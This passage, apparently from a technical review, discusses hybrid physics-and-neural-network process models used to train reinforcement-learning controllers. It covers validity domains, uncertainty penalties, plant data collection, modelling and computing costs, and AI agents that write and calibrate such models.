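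### Drawing the boundary

The simplest boundary is a range for each input. If x_j is one of the network's inputs and x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ its value in record i, the rule is

minᵢ x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ x_j ≤ maxᵢ x_j⁽ⁱ⁾.

Limiting each variable to its recorded range is easy to compute but usually allows far too many states. Suppose the feed contains 1 mole of A per litre, F/V is 0.1 per minute, and the rate is k·C, with k equal to 0.05 per minute at 325 kelvin, 0.1 at 335 and 0.2 at 345. The steady concentration is then 0.67 moles per litre at 325 kelvin, 0.5 at 335 and 0.33 at 345, because a hotter tank uses up more A. If the records scatter around these concentrations by up to 0.05, they cover temperatures from 325 to 345 kelvin and concentrations from about 0.28 to 0.72.

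A tank at 345 kelvin with a concentration of 0.67 moles per litre passes both range checks, although the plant has never run at both values at once. This combination is dangerous because the true reaction rate is 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.13 moles per litre per minute, twice the rate at the hottest steady point. With J at 200 kelvin for each mole per litre, the reaction would warm the tank by about 27 kelvin a minute before accounting for cooling. A network with no data nearby could return a much lower rate, and a policy would then learn that it can safely heat a tank with this much A.

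The convex hull is a tighter boundary. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. Every point inside it is a weighted average of recorded points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Because its sides are straight, a set of linear inequalities, A·x ≤ b, describes it completely. For the records above, these are approximately

325 ≤ T ≤ 345 and 0.45 ≤ C + (T − 335)/60 ≤ 0.55.

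At 345 kelvin and 0.67, the middle expression is 0.83, so the hull excludes the dangerous combination. The hull covers less than a quarter of the area that the separate ranges allow.

Kahrs and Marquardt, in *Bewertung und iterative Verbesserung von rigoros-empirischen Hybridmodellen*, drew one hull for each network in a hybrid model of a simulated ethylene glycol plant. In the plant, ethylene oxide and water react to form glycol, some of which reacts further into heavier by-products, and a separator returns unreacted feed to the reactor. Each of the three networks computed one reaction rate from two concentrations. They fitted the model to 50 noisy data points, generated by varying only the flow and composition of the feed.

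With everything else fixed, the hulls allowed no feed conditions beyond the recorded ones. They did allow separator temperatures other than 335 kelvin, the only one recorded, and the model's predictions were reliable there too. The model could be used much further from the records when several settings changed together. Kahrs and Marquardt searched for the highest glycol yield within the hulls, and the best point raised the yield from 42.8% to 47.7%, with the separator 15 kelvin hotter and 29% less feed. The concentrations given to the networks stayed within the recorded data, even though the plant settings were far outside it.

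Kahrs and Marquardt also computed confidence intervals for the predictions, which, unlike a hull, reflect how densely the data cover each area. They recommend using both the hull and the intervals. Bae, Lee and colleagues, in *Hybrid Modeling of Bioreactor Systems Using First Principles and Deep Neural Networks*, propose the same two checks for choosing how to feed a bioreactor.

A hull has no way to represent a gap inside the data. A plant that makes one grade of product at 325 kelvin and another at 345 may have no records from in between, but the hull covers the whole span. One-class classification can leave the gap out. It learns a boundary from examples of one kind only, here the recorded conditions. The version based on a support vector machine accepts a point x if

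Σᵢ αᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b ≥ 0.

Each record xᵢ that the fit retains adds a bump of height αᵢ centred on that record, and the negative number b sets how high the total must be for the classifier to accept a point. If γ makes a bump fall to 37% of its height at a distance of 5 kelvin, less than 2% remains at 10 kelvin. The classifier would then reject 335 kelvin, halfway between the two grades. With a much smaller γ it would accept the gap between the grades again, and with a much larger one it would accept only a small region around each record.

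*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) describes a way to check for gaps in the data, which are hard to see when there are many inputs. It uses persistent homology, which grows a ball around every data point and records which separate clusters and holes survive over a wide range of ball sizes. This check can miss problems such as a banana-shaped cloud of data, which has no holes or gaps but whose convex hull still covers the empty space inside the bend.

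Zhu and Burer's own proposal adds the recorded outcomes to the hull, so an input and its predicted outcome must together be a weighted average of recorded inputs and outcomes. In their example, the true cost is (x − 1.75)², and the model is a poor one, a straight line fitted to four measurements between x = 1 and x = 3. Within the ordinary hull, the line puts the lowest cost at x = 1, where it predicts 0.09 and the true cost is 0.56. The extended hull excludes that prediction because no weighted average of the records gives such a low cost at x = 1. The best remaining choice is x = 1.37, where the line predicts 0.28 and the true cost is 0.14.

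They compared the boundaries in 37,800 experiments on seven standard test functions with two to ten inputs. At the chosen optimum, the extended hull gave a smaller prediction error than the ordinary one in over 60% of cases. None of the functions described a plant. The extended hull also limits what reinforcement learning can find, because a weighted average of recorded outcomes can't be better than the best of them. If the outcome is profit, the model can never predict more than the highest profit already recorded at the plant. Applying the extended hull to the reaction rate would make more sense, since a good policy can combine familiar rates in a new way.

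Hulls work best with few inputs. Zhu and Burer cite an argument that with 100 or more inputs, new data almost never fall inside the hull of the old data, so the boundary would exclude nearly everything. The serial structure has a practical advantage here because its rate network may need only two or three inputs.

Another approach does without an explicit shape. The engineer fits N networks to the same records from different random starting weights and measures how much their rates r₁ to r_N differ from their mean r̄:

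u(C, T) = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²].

The networks tend to agree near the data because they all have to match the same measurements. Further away, they have no measurements to match and can diverge. Frauenknecht and colleagues define the trusted region as the states and actions for which a measure of such disagreement stays below a threshold. The engineer has to choose a new threshold for each plant because, as *UNIQ* (2026) points out, the scale of the disagreement depends on the task.

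Networks can also agree and be wrong, as the 20 pairs in Dake and colleagues' vinyl acetate study did. Errors in the equations are worse. If deposits have reduced the cooling and the model doesn't account for it, every network fitted to the temperature learns the same excess reaction, and they agree perfectly. A validity domain protects against missing data but not against errors like this. Kahrs and Marquardt say that both of their checks assume the equations are correct and correctly connected to the networks.

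### Keeping the policy inside

The strictest way to use a boundary is to end the simulated run when the policy crosses it. MOReL, a method for learning from fixed records, does this with a boundary based on how much its models disagree. *UNIQ* describes the area beyond it as a "HALT" region with a very large penalty for entering. The penalty is essential because a policy whose rewards are never above zero, as in the *PC-Gym* reactor, would otherwise gain by leaving the trusted region early.

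Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a simulated run when it reaches the boundary or when its accumulated uncertainty passes a second limit. The second rule catches runs in which every step looks acceptable but small errors have built up.

Restricting the actions is hard. In the reactor example, the policy sets the water temperature, which isn't an input to the rate network, so no fixed limit on that temperature keeps C and T inside the hull. The environment would have to compute the next state for the proposed setting and, if that state is outside the hull, substitute the nearest setting that keeps it inside. Looking one step ahead may not be enough, because a hot tank full of A can keep heating up even with the coldest water available.

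Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a filter with a longer horizon. A second policy, trained on long simulated runs, replaces each proposed action with the closest one that avoids both later failures and uncertain regions. The filter reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though it gives no strict guarantee. A policy trained with such a filter should also run with it on the plant, since the policy may have learned to propose actions that the filter replaced during training.

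The third option leaves the policy free to cross the boundary but charges it for doing so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form, which goes back to a method called MOPO:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action, u the model's uncertainty and λ the price of uncertainty.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose the reactor's records cover only 325 to 335 kelvin, and the reward is the conversion in percent minus 0.4 for every kelvin above 300, to pay for heating. The policy can run at 335 kelvin or at 315. Five networks predict conversions of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52% at 335 kelvin, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% at 315. The average is 50% in both cases, but the true conversion is 50% in the warm tank and 20% in the cold one. With u as the standard deviation of the predicted conversions and λ = 1:

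| Operating point | Predicted reward | Uncertainty u | Penalised reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 335 kelvin, inside the records | 36 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 36 |
| 315 kelvin, outside the records | 44 | 14.1 | 29.9 | 14 |

Without the penalty, training favours the cold tank and loses 22 points on the plant. The penalty of 14.1 is less than half the actual error of 30, but it is enough to make training correctly favour the warm tank.

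If the five networks happen to agree as closely at 315 kelvin as at 335, the uncertainty u is 1.4 at both points, so the penalty lowers both rewards equally and no value of λ can correct the choice. If u at 315 kelvin were 5, λ would have to exceed 2.2 to correct it, and an engineer who had set λ to 1 would still get the wrong policy. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often degrade policies trained this way.

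The right λ can't be determined from the records. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that trains a set of policies, from optimistic to pessimistic, instead of committing to one level of caution. During fine-tuning on the real system, it chooses among them according to the state. For a plant, this postpones the decision until there is evidence for it, but it also means trying the more optimistic policies on real equipment.

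### Simulators that withhold an answer

A plan can stay close to the data and still be unsafe. In wastewater treatment, for example, blowing less air into the tanks saves energy but can increase emissions of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The simulator in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) predicts whether an operator's proposed air supply for the coming hours will keep emissions under a limit, and it can withhold approval. The model is purely data-driven, but the same checks could be used with a hybrid one.

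One check measures how far a plan is from past operation. It finds the ten recorded situations most similar to the present one, then measures how far they are from it and how far the proposed plan is from what the plant did in them. It combines the two distances, giving more weight to the second. As with C and T, a setting that is ordinary in itself can be unusual for the plant's current state.

The other check tests the model for contradictions. The software reruns the plan in segments, cutting it where the controls or the inflow change most sharply. If the uncut run stays below the limit but a segmented run crosses it, the software withdraws its approval and returns the segmented run as a counterexample. In one case, the uncut run predicted a peak of 0.043 against a limit of 0.047. Cutting the run where the air supply changed raised the predicted peak to 0.055, and a detailed mechanistic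 simulator put the true peak at 0.060. The software can also reopen a plan it rejected as unfamiliar if the plan's other scores look normal.

Simethy and colleagues tested the checks by replaying records from two Danish plants, without controlling either. At one plant, the distance check alone approved unsafe plans at a rate of 26.6%, and adding the second check reduced this to 4.7%. At the other, the two checks together approved no unsafe plans but also rejected safe ones. Reopening some of these raised the share of accepted plans from 54% to 63% without approving any unsafe ones.

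For 16-step plans in the mechanistic simulator, where the true outcome is known, the second check caught 93 of the 187 plans that the learned model had wrongly called safe, and it blocked only 16 of 653 safe ones. For 24-step plans, it caught none of the 194 wrongly called safe. This suggests that the check would work poorly for training episodes of 60 steps.

The study used no reinforcement learning, and a policy would put more strain on the checks than an operator does. Unsafe outcomes were concentrated among the plans that saved the most energy, so rewarding a policy for saving energy would push it towards those plans. Simethy and colleagues add that someone could evade the second check by avoiding sharp changes in the controls. A policy could do the same without any intent, because training would favour smooth plans if they passed more often and earned more reward. The policy would then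 exploit the check as well as the model.

### Extending the domain with plant data

New measurements can widen the range of conditions covered by the model's data. After their first search, Kahrs and Marquardt collected data near the best point, refitted the model and searched again, which raised the yield from 47.7% to 55.2%. They propose repeating this until the best point no longer lies on the boundary.

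Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023), in *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, extend the domain while the controller is running. Their column recovers solvent from the leftover liquid of batch processes, so its feed varies a good deal. The model is a parallel hybrid, in which a simplified mechanistic model predicts the product compositions y and a network predicts the error e:

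ỹ = y + η·e.

The weight η is close to 1 where a one-class classifier recognises the conditions, and falls smoothly to 0 elsewhere. Outside the data, the controller therefore relies on the mechanistic model alone. A reinforcement-learning agent operated a detailed simulator of the column for 14 simulated days to collect data covering a wide range of conditions. The controller itself was a predictive one, and the tests used the same simulator in place of the plant.

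When the feed dropped by about 40%, the column left the validity domain and the network's contribution faded out. The controller then performed like one with only the simplified model, which took about three hours to bring the main product back to its target purity. A controller that used the network everywhere recovered much faster, because the network's correction was still good outside the domain. Those conditions had been excluded for lack of evidence that the correction would hold there.

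Elsheikh and colleagues deal with this by checking the discarded correction against new measurements. If η has been below 0.99 for the last four steps, the software compares the network's predictions over those steps with the assumption that the error stays constant. If the network was more accurate, the software adds the new conditions to the classifier's data and redraws the boundary, leaving the network unchanged. The controller with this addition tracked the purity target better than the one with a fixed boundary.

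This check doesn't work during training, because a simulated run produces no new measurements. The domain can grow only between rounds of training, after someone has run a policy on the plant. Four accurate steps are also weak evidence that a model will be accurate over a whole episode. Outside the domain, where the network is faded out, a policy can still exploit the simplified model's errors.

The source of the new data matters. In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection*, the March 2026 study of a fluid heated from below, all the policies learned to merge the four circulating cells of fluid into two larger ones, which reduces convection. Random heating almost never produces two cells, so the model fitted to random actions couldn't predict them. This explains why the policies trained on it stopped improving so early.

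The team kept refitting the other model with data collected from the detailed simulation under the current policy. This model learned to predict the two-cell state, so the policies trained on it could keep improving. But it became less accurate in the four-cell state where each run starts, probably because its data contained too few unskilled actions. This explains the policies' slower start. An engineer refitting a plant model would therefore benefit from keeping the old records alongside the new ones, so that the domain where the model is reliable grows instead of moving.

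Neither learned model was accurate enough on its own, but finishing the training in the detailed simulation made up for this. A policy that started in the refitted model reached a Nusselt number of 2.75 after 200,000 further interactions in the simulation, and its training took less than two and a half hours in total. Training only in the simulation reached 2.74 but needed twice as many interactions there and just over four hours. Both learned models were purely data-driven, so the results can't show whether built-in physics would have made them reliable over a wider range.

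Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the same cycle on a small, real one-wheeled robot. The robot collects data under the current policy, the model and its trusted region grow, and the next policy trains in the larger region. After 11 minutes of real operation, the policy clearly outperformed a predictive controller. But a robot that falls over can start again, while few failures in a chemical plant are as harmless. New plant data will usually have to come from small steps just beyond the trusted region's boundary, with operators watching.

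### What caution can cost

A boundary or a penalty excludes good operating points along with bad ones. In the reactor case above, the tank could also run at 345 kelvin, ten kelvin hotter than any record. The true conversion there is 67%, and the reward after the deduction for extra heat is 48.7, compared with 36 at 335 kelvin. Suppose the networks predict this correctly on average but disagree by 15 points. With λ = 1, the penalised reward is 33.7, just below the 34.6 of the familiar point, so training rejects the higher temperature. Nothing in the records distinguishes this real gain from the false one that the penalty removed at 315 kelvin.

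Kahrs and Marquardt would have lost at least 7.5 percentage points of yield on the glycol plant if they had stopped at the boundary of their first data set. The best point within that boundary lay on its edge, which suggested that a better one might lie beyond it.

The search may give no hint of a better operating point outside the domain. If the yield falls towards the edge of the data and rises again further out, the search settles on a peak inside the domain and the rule for collecting more data never applies. The better point then stays undiscovered unless someone tries those conditions for another reason.

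## What do hybrid models cost in effort, fit and computing time?

Engineers have to build and maintain a hybrid model, as well as run plant trials to widen its validity domain. The model may also fit the plant's usual data less closely than an unconstrained network, and it can take much longer to run.

### Building and maintaining the model

To build a data-driven model, an engineer chooses the inputs, the outputs and a type of network. For a hybrid model, the engineer must also choose the equations and where to put the learned component. In *On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles*, Mukherjee, Giridhar and Bhattacharyya (2026) note that engineers still decide largely from experience which predictions need correcting, which variables the network receives, and whether it corrects the predictions themselves or the constants inside the equations. With ten candidate inputs,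 there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of inputs for a single structure.

Mukherjee and colleagues automated the search. For a simulated reactor that cracks acetone into methane and ketene, their program found a satisfactory model after trying 29 candidates in 22.4 seconds. The engineer still has to write the mechanistic model and set an acceptable error for each output. The program scores candidates on their fit to the data, with a penalty for each extra adjustable parameter. The score doesn't include whether a candidate obeys the balances, so the search can select a structure that violates them.

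Engineers can also break a mass balance by taking shortcuts. Caspari and colleagues modelled a real test plant in which water flows between three tanks and a reservoir. In a full mass balance, each unknown flow appears twice, as a loss from one vessel and a gain in the next. The team instead gave each of the four vessels its own learned term. The model predicted the levels closely and worked well in a predictive controller, but nothing forces the four terms to add up to zero, so the model can create or lose water. This shortcut becomes impractical in larger models, which can have thousands of states and too few data to fit a correction for each. Someone who knows the process then has to pick out the few phenomena that the equations describe badly.

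The equations also need parameter values. In the reactor example, V comes from the tank drawings and J from the heat of reaction and the properties of the liquid, but the engineer has to estimate κ from plant data.

Those data rarely satisfy the balances exactly. Suppose a separator's feed meter reads 100 kilograms a minute, with a standard error of 1, and its two outlet meters read 62 and 41, each with a standard error of 2. The outflows exceed the feed by 3. Data reconciliation closes the gap by adjusting each reading in proportion to its variance, here 1, 4 and 4. The feed becomes 100.33 and the outflows 60.67 and 39.67. If the gap always has the same sign, a leak or a badly calibrated meter is more likely than random error, and someone has to find it.

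A data-driven model can reproduce inconsistent readings as they are, but in a serial hybrid the error distorts the learned rate, as an outdated κ does. For example, if the reactor converts half its feed and an analyser reads the feed concentration 5% too high, the learned rate will be 10% too high.

Maintenance can be easier with a hybrid model. If the plant installs a larger tank, the engineer changes V and keeps the learned rate. A data-driven model would need data from the new tank. A new catalyst changes the rate, so both models need refitting. For gradual changes, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (2026) describes software that keeps recalibrating a model from sensor data.

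Engineers' hours would be the natural measure of this work, but the studies cited here report errors, computing times and numbers of attempts instead. Data has a known price in at least one field. Schweidtmann and colleagues put a 250-millilitre culture of mammalian cells at several hundred dollars a run. In their example from the first section, known physics reduced the experiments needed from eight to four, which would save $2,000 at $500 each. That wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. If theory covered three of ten inputs, testing every combination of high and low values would take 128 runs instead of 1,024, saving $448,000 at the same price. Experimenters would normally test only a fraction of those combinations, but the value of theory still grows quickly with the number of inputs it covers.

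### Why a constraint can worsen the fit

A constraint can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, because it only narrows the set of functions the network can choose from. The loss of accuracy may be small. In a two-week test, the unconstrained model of the Syracuse office was only 0.03°C more accurate than the constrained one.

On new data, the result depends on how many records there are and whether the equations are right. The expected squared error is

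bias² + variance + measurement noise.

Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Variance is the error that comes from fitting to a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose that, for N records and leaving out the noise, a data-driven model of the reactor has a squared error of 200/N. The hybrid has fewer possibilities to choose between, so its variance is only 20/N, but one slightly wrong equation adds a squared bias of 1:

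| Records | Data-driven model | Hybrid, slightly wrong equation | Hybrid, correct equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 180 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

With few records, even a slightly wrong equation makes a hybrid model more accurate, because it removes more variance than it adds bias. Beyond 180 records, the equation makes the model less accurate, and more data can't correct the bias.

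Schweidtmann and colleagues advise starting with only the knowledge that is certain, then adding more and checking each time whether the model improves. For a training environment, that check should include operating conditions that were left out when the model was fitted. Under the conditions used for fitting, a correct equation may look useless because the network has already learned its effect.

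The acetone reactor is an extreme case of poor fit. Its mechanistic model treats the rate constant as fixed, although the temperature varies. These are the typical errors in outlet temperature on the training data:

| Model | Temperature error (kelvin) | Keeps the model's balances? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic model alone | 149.8 | Yes |
| Network corrects the predictions (parallel) | 51.3 | No |
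| Network turns the mechanistic predictions into new ones | 8.4 | No |
| Network supplies the rate constant (serial) | 865.4 | Yes |
| Two-stage combination found by the search | 6.4 | No |

Bias alone can't explain the serial model's result, because its network could have matched the mechanistic model by always returning the original constant. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained the network to match separately estimated values of the constant, not the temperatures. The energy balance may have magnified the remaining errors, because it divides the supplied heat by the acetone concentration alone, ignoring the heat held by the products. The predicted temperature therefore rises sharply if the model overestimates how much acetone is consumed.

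In the cooler and separator downstream, the serial approach fitted some outputs better than direct corrections did and others much worse, so a single hybrid model can contain equations that improve the fit and others that worsen it. A network that adjusted the heat-transfer constant and the equilibrium ratios predicted the fraction of acetone in the vapour with a typical error of 0.0013, against 0.0051 for the best direct correction. When the team used the serial approach for every output, the temperature errors exceeded 100 kelvin, while direct corrections kept them to 16 kelvin or less.

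### Time to fit and time to simulate

A hybrid model needs fitting only occasionally, but fitting can take a lot of effort and computing time. Schweidtmann and colleagues explain that when fitting whole trajectories, the solver has to work through each run in time order. Extra processors therefore can't speed up a single run, though they can test several random starting points at once. Caspari and colleagues tried to fit the equations and networks together and met severe numerical difficulties, which is one reason they prefer to estimate the rates first. They expect a final round of joint fitting to require a great deal of computation for all but simple models.

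Simulation costs something at every training step. The last two rows of this table use the step times of the cooling-plant and hot-rolling simulators from the section on policies:

| Time per step | Time for one million steps |
|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 2.8 hours |
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 10 seconds (cooling plant) | 116 days |
| 63 seconds (hot rolling, including learning and network delays) | About 2 years |

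Running 100 copies of the environment at once could reduce 11.6 days to 2.8 hours, though the total amount of computing stays the same.

Stiff equations are a common cause of slow steps. Suppose the reactor contains a short-lived intermediate that decays with a rate constant of 1,000 per second. A simple explicit solver, which calculates the next state directly from the present one, becomes unstable if its internal steps are longer than 0.002 seconds. A control step of 25 seconds needs at least 12,500 internal steps, each with a call to the network, even if the temperature barely changes.

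An implicit solver can take much longer internal steps, but it must solve a set of equations at each one, usually through a series of linear approximations. Solving n linear equations by a general method takes about 2n³/3 operations. This is about 5 operations for the two-state reactor example and about 11 billion for the bioreactor model that Caspari and colleagues used, which has 30 differential and more than 2,500 algebraic equations. Good solvers need far fewer operations because each equation contains only a few of the variables, but large models remain slow.

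The learned component alone can make a model stiff. At constant temperature, a concentration error in the reactor example decays at the rate F/V + ∂r/∂C, so an explicit solver must take short steps where the network's output r rises steeply with C. If the policy spends much of its training there, a timing test at normal conditions will underestimate the total computing time.

An engineer can speed up training by running the hybrid model on many combinations of state and action, then fitting a fast neural network, called a surrogate, to the results. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* reports that surrogates can be orders of magnitude faster. If the hybrid model takes one second per step, generating 50,000 examples takes 13.9 hours. A million training steps would then take 17 minutes on a surrogate that runs at one millisecond per step, compared with 11.6 days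 on the hybrid model.

But the surrogate is a one-step predictor, and it satisfies the balances only approximately. The engineer can keep the energy balance exact by having the network predict only the next concentration and calculating the temperature. With the cooling off, the balance for z = T + J·C has an exact solution over a step of length Δt:

z_next = z_f + (z − z_f)·e^(−FΔt/V)

T_next = z_next − J·C_next.

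When the cooling is on, the surrogate also has to predict how much heat the water removes, and any error in that prediction directly affects the predicted temperature. Testing the finished policy in the original hybrid model can reveal whether the policy exploits errors the surrogate introduced, but not whether it exploits errors the surrogate copied from the hybrid model.

### Evidence from structural monitoring

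*From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (Bradley, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracy and training time in five studies of bridges, aircraft structures and a metal plate. Most of the models are Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing new conditions with recorded ones. Their training time rises roughly with the cube of the number of records, so adding physics to the model can shorten training by reducing the data needed.

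The team measured how long each model took to train with just enough data to reach a target error, given as a percentage of the variance in the measurements. They reported carbon emissions, but assumed constant power, so the percentages apply equally to time:

| Task | Built-in knowledge | Target error | Change in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge deflection | Straight-line effect of temperature | 10% | +38.7% |
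| Bridge deflection | Straight-line effect of temperature | 30% | −50.0% |
| Wing vibration, few records | Exact period | 10% | +42.9% |
| Wing vibration, many records | Exact period | 10% | −89.7% |
| Locating damage in a plate | Position of the edges | 10% | −35.5% |

In the bridge results, the straight line helped the model reach a modest accuracy from little data, but it made a higher accuracy harder to reach because it was only roughly right.

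*Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, an earlier paper by Bradley and Cross (2026), explains the wing results. With many records, the model given the exact period needed data from 20% of the test range, while the black box needed 80%. A model given the period only to within 10% needed 60%, yet took about 66% longer to train than the black box because it had more constants to fit. With few records, including the period reduced the data needed from 63 points to 27, which was too small a reduction to make up for fitting the extra constants.

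With 600 records, the plate model with built-in edges trained 25.9 times faster than a standard black box of equal accuracy. This was the largest speed-up, but it came from a mathematical approximation and had little to do with physics. A black box with the same approximation reached the 10% target even sooner, with a saving of 58.1%.

In another study of a bridge in high winds, the grey-box model took longer to train than the black-box model but was more accurate. More data didn't close the gap, because the training records covered winds only up to 30 miles an hour and the test included stronger winds.

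Bradley and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which physics had already improved predictions, so their results probably overstate the benefit of adding physics. They left out networks with physical penalties, citing two studies in which these needed more computation to train than ordinary networks. They also timed only training, and none of their models has to solve a reactor's differential equations at every step.

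### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents can already do some of the modelling work. In *CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents turned written requests and flow diagrams into working mechanistic models of chemical processes. It completed 75 of 82 test requests (91.5%), and 75 of the 82 needed at least one round of debugging. The success rate fell to 18.3% without the debugging agent and to zero without supplied chemical-engineering knowledge.

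A request counted as completed if the resulting model passed the system's checks and could be solved. The model didn't have to match a plant or every detail of the reference design, and the average score for matching the connections between units was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. The agents ran on fairly small open language models, so stronger ones might do better.

The most direct test of hybrid modelling comes from health and materials science. In *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?*, Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write both the equations and the neural network. With two earlier methods, only about 70% of the programs ran, and the better method had larger errors than ordinary neural networks on five of nine datasets. With the team's own agent, which explores several versions and changes one part at a time, 84–99% of the programs ran,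 and the average error was lower than that of the ordinary networks on all nine datasets.

Agents can also calibrate existing models. In *TuneBench*, Pomarico, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave agents models of a generator and a battery system on a power grid, with up to 15 simulations to match a target response. Only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 matched every target accurately, in median times of 17.6 to 67.5 minutes. Two conventional search methods did worse, even with 150 simulations. The targets came from the models' own equations with different settings, so a perfect match was possible, which it wouldn't be for a plant that the equations describe incompletely. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), an agent calibrating a cancer model with ten unknowns matched or beat an advanced optimiser with about one-seventh of the model runs.

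Good calibration includes recognising when the parameters being tuned aren't the source of the error. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations via the Model Context* (2026), an agent's first simulation of a granular material gave a peak strength five times the target. The agent declared the simulation invalid instead of changing the material's parameters to correct the result. An optimiser given only the error would have kept adjusting them. This was a single session, so it can't show how reliably agents catch such mistakes.

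These studies compare agents with other software, not with engineers, so they don't show how many working hours an agent saves. They do suggest that writing and calibrating equations is getting easier, but checking whether the equations describe a particular plant still requires measurements from it.

### The cheapest adequate model

A mechanistic model usually takes the least effort if a simulator already exists from the plant's design, or if the rate law has a known form with a few constants to fit. It needs little data, and if the model runs too slowly, a surrogate can help.

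A hybrid model is worth the extra work when the balances are reliable but the reaction rate is unknown, and when the policy will have to operate with flows or feeds that the records don't cover. The work is easier to justify if experiments are expensive or if the reactor runs hot enough for prediction errors to grow. There is less reason to do it if the engineer doubts the equations and has plenty of data.

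A data-driven model takes the least effort when errors fade quickly and existing records already cover the conditions the policy will visit, including deliberate changes to the control inputs. It can also be enough when fresh plant data keep correcting the model during training, as in the simulated reactor where Mayfrank and colleagues found only a small benefit from physics. If the records lack that coverage, the comparison should include the effort of running new experiments. For a plant as simple as that reactor, writing two balances probably takes less effort than running one such experiment.
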